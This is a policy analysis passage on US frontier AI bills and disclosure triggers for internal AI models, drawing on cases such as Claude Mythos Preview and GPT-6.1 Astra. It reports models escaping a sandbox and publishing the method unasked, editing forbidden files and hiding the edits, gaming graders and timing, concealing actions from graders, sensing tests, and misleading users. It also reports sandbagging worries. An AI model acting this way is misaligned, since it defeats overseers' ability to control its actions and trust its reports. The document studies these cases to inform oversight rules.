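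Many state lawmakers still consider the draft's three-year freeze too great a concession. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing it, warning that technology companies would use it in court to strike down state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier AI bill failed after the White House opposed it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said on a panel with Schruers in December. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no end date, so by his reasoning it is worse than the draft. Yet Fiefia accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

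Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Under that approach, federal law would override a state rule only where the two directly conflicted.

The bill's timetable supports the critics. The ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the first assessments by verifiers could come later still. If courts accepted the sponsors' view of which laws the ban covers, California could not enforce its framework requirement during that year, and nothing would have replaced it yet.

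The ban could also stop states from going further on research automation. In November, California officials recommended requiring developers to be open about automated AI research, which the FRONTIER Act as introduced does not do. If the Legislature adopted such a requirement as a way to manage catastrophic risk, a developer could ask a court to block it. A simple requirement to publish the share of research done by AI might survive, since it need not mention catastrophic risk, but a company would very probably challenge it.

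### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan has begun to change the bill. On 19 November she published an outline that would override state laws only if they are less protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require companies to report more kinds of incidents. Companies would face new disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which new models are built largely by AI systems.

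That would give the bill its first specific duty on research automation. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November. If the new duty applied only when people were barely involved, a company with human supervisors could claim exemption, much as it could under the wording "when unprompted". Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Obernolte had hoped for an Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on his bill that month and a full House vote in December. Neither his bill nor the AI Incident Reporting Act had become law by early December. If Congress does not pass a bill before its term ends in early January, the bill lapses and its supporters must reintroduce it.

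Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and opposes any federal law that would stop states from going further. Moran co-chairs a new bipartisan AI safety caucus of more than two dozen members. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Their bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research. Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety rules, but a Republican president could still veto them.

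## When disclosure falls due: release, capability, schedule or incident

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require disclosure when a company releases a model, at regular dates, and after a serious incident. Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 article instead based disclosure on the discovery of a major new capability, and Kokotajlo later tied his public leaderboard to benchmark scores. Outsiders might hear about an internal model in its first weeks, half a year later or never, depending on which event triggers disclosure.

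### An invented model under four triggers

Suppose a company finishes the main training of a model in month 0, and its researchers start using it in month 1. In month 2, after further training and with better tools, the model crosses a threshold for dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks by itself. It escapes from a sandbox in month 4. The company releases it in month 7 or not at all.

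The model and dates are invented. The table assumes that the capability, schedule and incident rules all cover internal models, and that the company published its last six-monthly report in month 0.

| Trigger | First disclosure if the company releases the model | First disclosure if it never does | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Month 7 | Never | Capabilities, test results and safeguards of the released version |
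| Capability | Month 2, if the company tests for the ability then | The same | That a model has a particular ability |
| Schedule | Month 6 | Month 6 | Risks and safeguards of the models in use |
| Incident | Month 4, within days of discovery | The same | What went wrong, though perhaps only officials learn it |

Researchers have had the model for one month when the capability notice is due and for six months when the system card is due. But the date of the notice depends on when the company runs its tests, so if the company doesn't test for hacking skill until month 6, the notice comes in month 6 too.

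How soon a scheduled report covers a new model depends on when the last report came out. If a six-monthly report came out in month 1, the day before researchers got the model, the next is due in month 7, no sooner than the system card. On average, a new development goes unreported for half the reporting interval, which is three months for a six-monthly report and six weeks for a quarterly one. An incident report comes quickly, but a company has nothing to file if the model behaves well or nobody notices an escape.

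The disclosures also differ in content. A notice in month 2 cannot cover an escape that happens in month 4, and a report on the escape may leave out the model's other abilities. The scheduled report can cover both, but the company will have had two months to deal with the escape before anyone outside reads about it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has documented the early use of Claude Mythos Preview unusually well. According to its *System Card* (2026), staff began using the first early version on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model and published the card six weeks later, on 7 April. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), offered access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic did not plan a general release.

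Neither document gives the date Anthropic first told the US government. The announcement mentions only "ongoing discussions" with officials. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the company said it briefed senior officials before the launch. An unnamed company official told the Miami Herald that Anthropic had briefed, among others, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

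The first briefing probably took place in March. Claw Times, a secondary source, dates an Axios report about Anthropic's private warnings to 29 March, 33 days after internal use began. In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the policy commentator Dave Kasten estimates that the government took about a month to learn of the model. This is consistent with that date, although officials may have known some time before the press did. Claw Times also reports that a data leak exposed the model's existence on 26 March, so the public first learned of it by accident, 12 days before the announcement.

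It is not always clear whether or when a model has been released. Anthropic noted that this was the first system card it had published without making the model generally available. The rule Anthropic proposed that June, which would require a card only for general access, would not have required this one. SB 53 can require a report once a third party has access, but many of the partners had already been using the model "for several weeks" by 7 April. A report was due well before the announcement if that early use counted as deployment, but 7 April was soon enough if it counted as testing.

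A scheduled report could easily have missed the whole six-week period. If a due date is equally likely to fall on any day of the year, the chance that it falls within a given six weeks is about 23 per cent (42/182) for a six-monthly report and 46 per cent for a quarterly one. Anthropic published its first risk report that February, and the most capable model it covered was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's policy requires an update between reports when a model is significantly more capable than those already covered, but only if the company releases it.

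If Ball and Kokotajlo's rule had been in force, with the Responsible Scaling Policy as Anthropic's safety plan, the company might not have had to give notice of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic restricted access largely because of those skills, but it says the policy did not require the restriction. The policy thresholds discussed in the card concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a misaligned model, and automated research.

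Internal use also produced a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of its sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. In another case, the model exploited a flaw to edit files it had no permission to change, and kept the edits out of the files' change history.

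The hidden edits come closest to California's definition of an incident, since the model seems to have concealed how it got around a control. But Anthropic would have had to report them only if they demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low, though higher than for earlier models, so a lawyer could have argued for or against reporting them. The public read about these episodes in the system card.

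Another incident became public when Bloomberg reported it two weeks after it happened. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that a group of unauthorised users got into the model on 7 April, the day it was announced. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because it counts unauthorised access as an incident only if it involves the model's weights and leads to death or injury.

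### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it had dropped the launch and gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. In internal tests, the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs by itself. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and sometimes carried on without checking with them, using outside tools and services even when that could be risky.

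A rule that requires a system card at release will therefore never apply to GPT-6.1 Astra. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the company hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model, the product of the first and usually most expensive stage of training. Those models will need system cards if OpenAI releases them. However, a rule that covers only the released model would not require the company to explain how GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved, how many employees had used it, or whether the base model was part of the problem.

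This result is perverse because outsiders have particular reason to know about a model that fails its safety tests. Under a release trigger, a company that cancels a launch does not have to explain what went wrong. The public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra because Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, chose to describe its problems to the Wall Street Journal.

A capability trigger might not have helped either. OpenAI's concerns were about the model's honesty and respect for limits, and a somewhat better version of GPT-6 Astra might not have crossed a new capability threshold. A scheduled report could have covered the model if the rule included models the company had tested or used since the previous report and then abandoned.

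OpenAI's handling of the original GPT-6 Astra was closer to what a capability trigger would require. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that by 10 August OpenAI had publicly said it was pausing parts of its work on the model. According to Axios, this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. On 1 September, Seetharaman of Reuters reported that OpenAI considered the model capable enough to need extra layers of safety during development and release.

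The launch followed on 3 September, so people had more than three weeks' warning. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI added at the launch that other models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. This disclosure bears directly on research automation, but it came after the training was over.

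### Reasons to wait for release

A release trigger still has the advantage that anyone can tell whether a system card is late, because everyone can see when a company puts a model on sale. A capability trigger is harder to check, because people outside the company can't see when a model first becomes able to, for example, break into a network.

By release, the company has also finished the model, and the card describes the version that customers will use. Anthropic changed the training of Mythos Preview several times because of the incidents, and found no clear case of the final version covering up wrongdoing. A card published in February would have described worse behaviour than the partners were likely to encounter. This is a good reason to inform customers at release, but employees were using the early versions in February, so a card about only the final model would leave out most of the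 internal risk.

Waiting also saves work. The Mythos Preview card runs to more than 240 pages, and the alignment assessment alone took "many hundreds of hours of expert time". Developers save many versions of a model during training, and writing a full card for each would be wasteful. A short notice about an internal model, or a chapter in a report that the company has to write anyway, would take far less work.

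The most serious argument against earlier public disclosure is that it could help thieves and hackers. METR accepts that keeping a model's existence or capabilities secret gives some security. In April, Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found were still unpatched. If Anthropic had announced the model's abilities in February, thieves would have known what to steal six weeks earlier, and other hackers might have started looking for the same flaws. This risk is a reason to tell officials before the public. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told an interviewer that the government "has to know about this stuff".

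In April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many of the unrepaired flaws, a technique that could reduce the conflict between secrecy and early disclosure. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. It reveals practically nothing about the document, but even a small change to the text produces a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the company had the same text in April.

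A developer could do the same with an internal model's test results, publishing the hash when staff began using the model and the results some months later. Readers could then check that nobody had changed the results in the meantime. Outsiders would learn almost nothing until the results were published, so the hash could not replace a warning.

### How capability thresholds fail

A capability trigger can cover a model that its developer never releases. It takes effect close to when the danger begins, and it creates little paperwork for harmless models. These advantages depend on someone correctly judging whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the Mythos Preview card is good evidence of how hard that has become.

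One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons. The company wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed it. A higher threshold concerns significant help with new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded that, on a "very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already met that description because they made experts generally more productive. The company had meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading scientist. It concluded that the model fell short of that and said it would probably revise the wording. A company required to file a notice when a model crosses a threshold could make the same argument, in good faith or bad.

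The threshold for automated research was no easier to apply. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Progress had accelerated with Mythos Preview, but the company attributed this to causes other than AI's contribution. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the employees.

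The responsible scaling officer made what the card calls a "qualitative judgment" that the model did not seem close to replacing the researchers. Anthropic thinks this decision was informed and published several of the model's mistakes to support it, but was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than for any earlier model. A company's duty to send a capability notice could therefore depend on the opinion of one of its own officials.

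Anthropic relied on judgement partly because its tests had become too easy. It used to give models a set of research tasks, and a model that failed them was very unlikely to be able to automate research. Mythos Preview beat the best human standard on all of them, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that the model was below the threshold. The model also solved every problem Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a public test of hacking skill, on all ten attempts. The next model will also score close to 100 per cent on such a benchmark, whether it is slightly better or far more dangerous.

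Scores can also depend on the tools a company gives the model. In one task, the model must speed up a piece of code, and Anthropic treats a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of expert work. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard tools and a 427-fold speedup with experimental ones, so the same model could pass or fail the 300-fold mark depending on its tools. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup.

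Mythos Preview also inflated some of its scores. In one research task, it found the data that the grader would use and trained on it. In another, it moved the slow part of the calculation outside the timed section. Anthropic excluded such runs, but a less careful company might count them and report a capability that its model does not have.

A model might also hold back. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. In one training episode, the model worked out how to hide some of its actions from the grader without mentioning this in its written reasoning. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns in its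 system card that awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment results can show.

These findings mostly concern how a model behaves, which matters for rules about dangerous tendencies, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. To avoid a capability trigger, a model would have to score badly on purpose. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found no instance of that in Mythos Preview. It remains a worry for later models, since a model that was good at deliberately underperforming would look like one that lacked the ability.

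### Tests at fixed points

A company can also delay a capability notice by postponing the test, but this is easier to fix. A rule could require tests at fixed points: before staff start using a model, before it gets many more users or wider permissions, after a set amount of further training, and every two months while it remains in use. Missing a test would then break the rule, whatever the result would have been. An auditor or employee could establish this by checking dates, without knowing anything about the model's abilities.

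In the invented example, the company would test the model in months 1 and 3, and would discover the hacking ability at the second test, one month after the model acquired it. A company that waited until month 6 would have been in breach for three months. If the tests work, the delay in discovering an ability cannot exceed the interval between tests.

The most important of these tests is the one before widespread internal use, which METR asked for. Developers have since adopted similar checks on model behaviour. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let employees use a new version as soon as its tests during training looked good enough. For Mythos Preview, it introduced a 24-hour review during which only a small group had access.

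Staff ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real internal coding requests, checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on dangerous-capability tests, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. They found no coherent misaligned goals, and research leaders approved wider use.

The review missed the worst behaviour, which emerged only during monitored internal use. Anthropic explained that the behaviour was rare and that its automated tester struggled to imitate very long working sessions. It also said that a small group could not reproduce the variety of tasks the whole company would give the model, and that having only one day encouraged people to look for the most obvious failures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important detail that others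 had overlooked.

A test before internal use is therefore worthwhile, but it has to be followed by more tests, with monitoring in between. Anthropic intends to repeat the review for future models and to run more of its tests with the tools its employees use. A rule could require the same, which would also stop a company from choosing weak tools to keep a score below the threshold. Because a duty to test doesn't include a duty to disclose, the company also has to be required to send the results to somebody outside, either as soon as a model crosses a threshold or in the next scheduled report.

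### Combinations

| Failure | What would cover it | What the rule would need |
|---|---|---|
| The company never releases the model | Capability, schedule or incident | Explicit coverage of internal use |
| It postpones a dangerous-capability test | Capability, with tests at fixed points | Test dates that an outsider can check |
| The threshold is disputed or the benchmark saturated | Schedule | The evidence as well as the company's conclusion |
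| A model becomes dangerous just after a report | Capability or incident | A deadline of days |
| A model evades controls without gaining a new ability | Incident or schedule | A definition of incident that does not require injury |
| The company cancels or retires a model between reports | Schedule | Coverage of every model tested or used since the last report |
| AI systems gradually take over the company's research | Schedule | A figure for automation in each report |

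Release and incident triggers together leave a large gap, because a company can use a very capable model for years without releasing it or having a reportable incident. Requiring scheduled reports as well closes most of that gap. Officials or the public would then hear about the model within one reporting interval, even if the company disputes that it has crossed any threshold.

Scheduled reports combined with incident reports are probably the simplest arrangement that works for internal models. Under a six-monthly schedule, however, a sudden gain in ability that causes no incident could stay hidden for up to six months. Requiring companies to report new capabilities would shorten that wait, but only if they also had to test at fixed points, since they could otherwise avoid reporting by not testing.

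Quarterly reports could achieve some of the same benefit. They would cut the longest wait for disclosure to three months without requiring agreement on a threshold, but the company would have to write twice as many reports.

The release trigger adds little for internal models once the other three are in place. Customers still need a system card when they get access, and the card can contain useful history, as it did for Mythos Preview. However, none of the four triggers would make a company disclose a problem that its tests and its employees had both missed. To find such a problem, someone outside the company would have to examine the model while the company was still using it.
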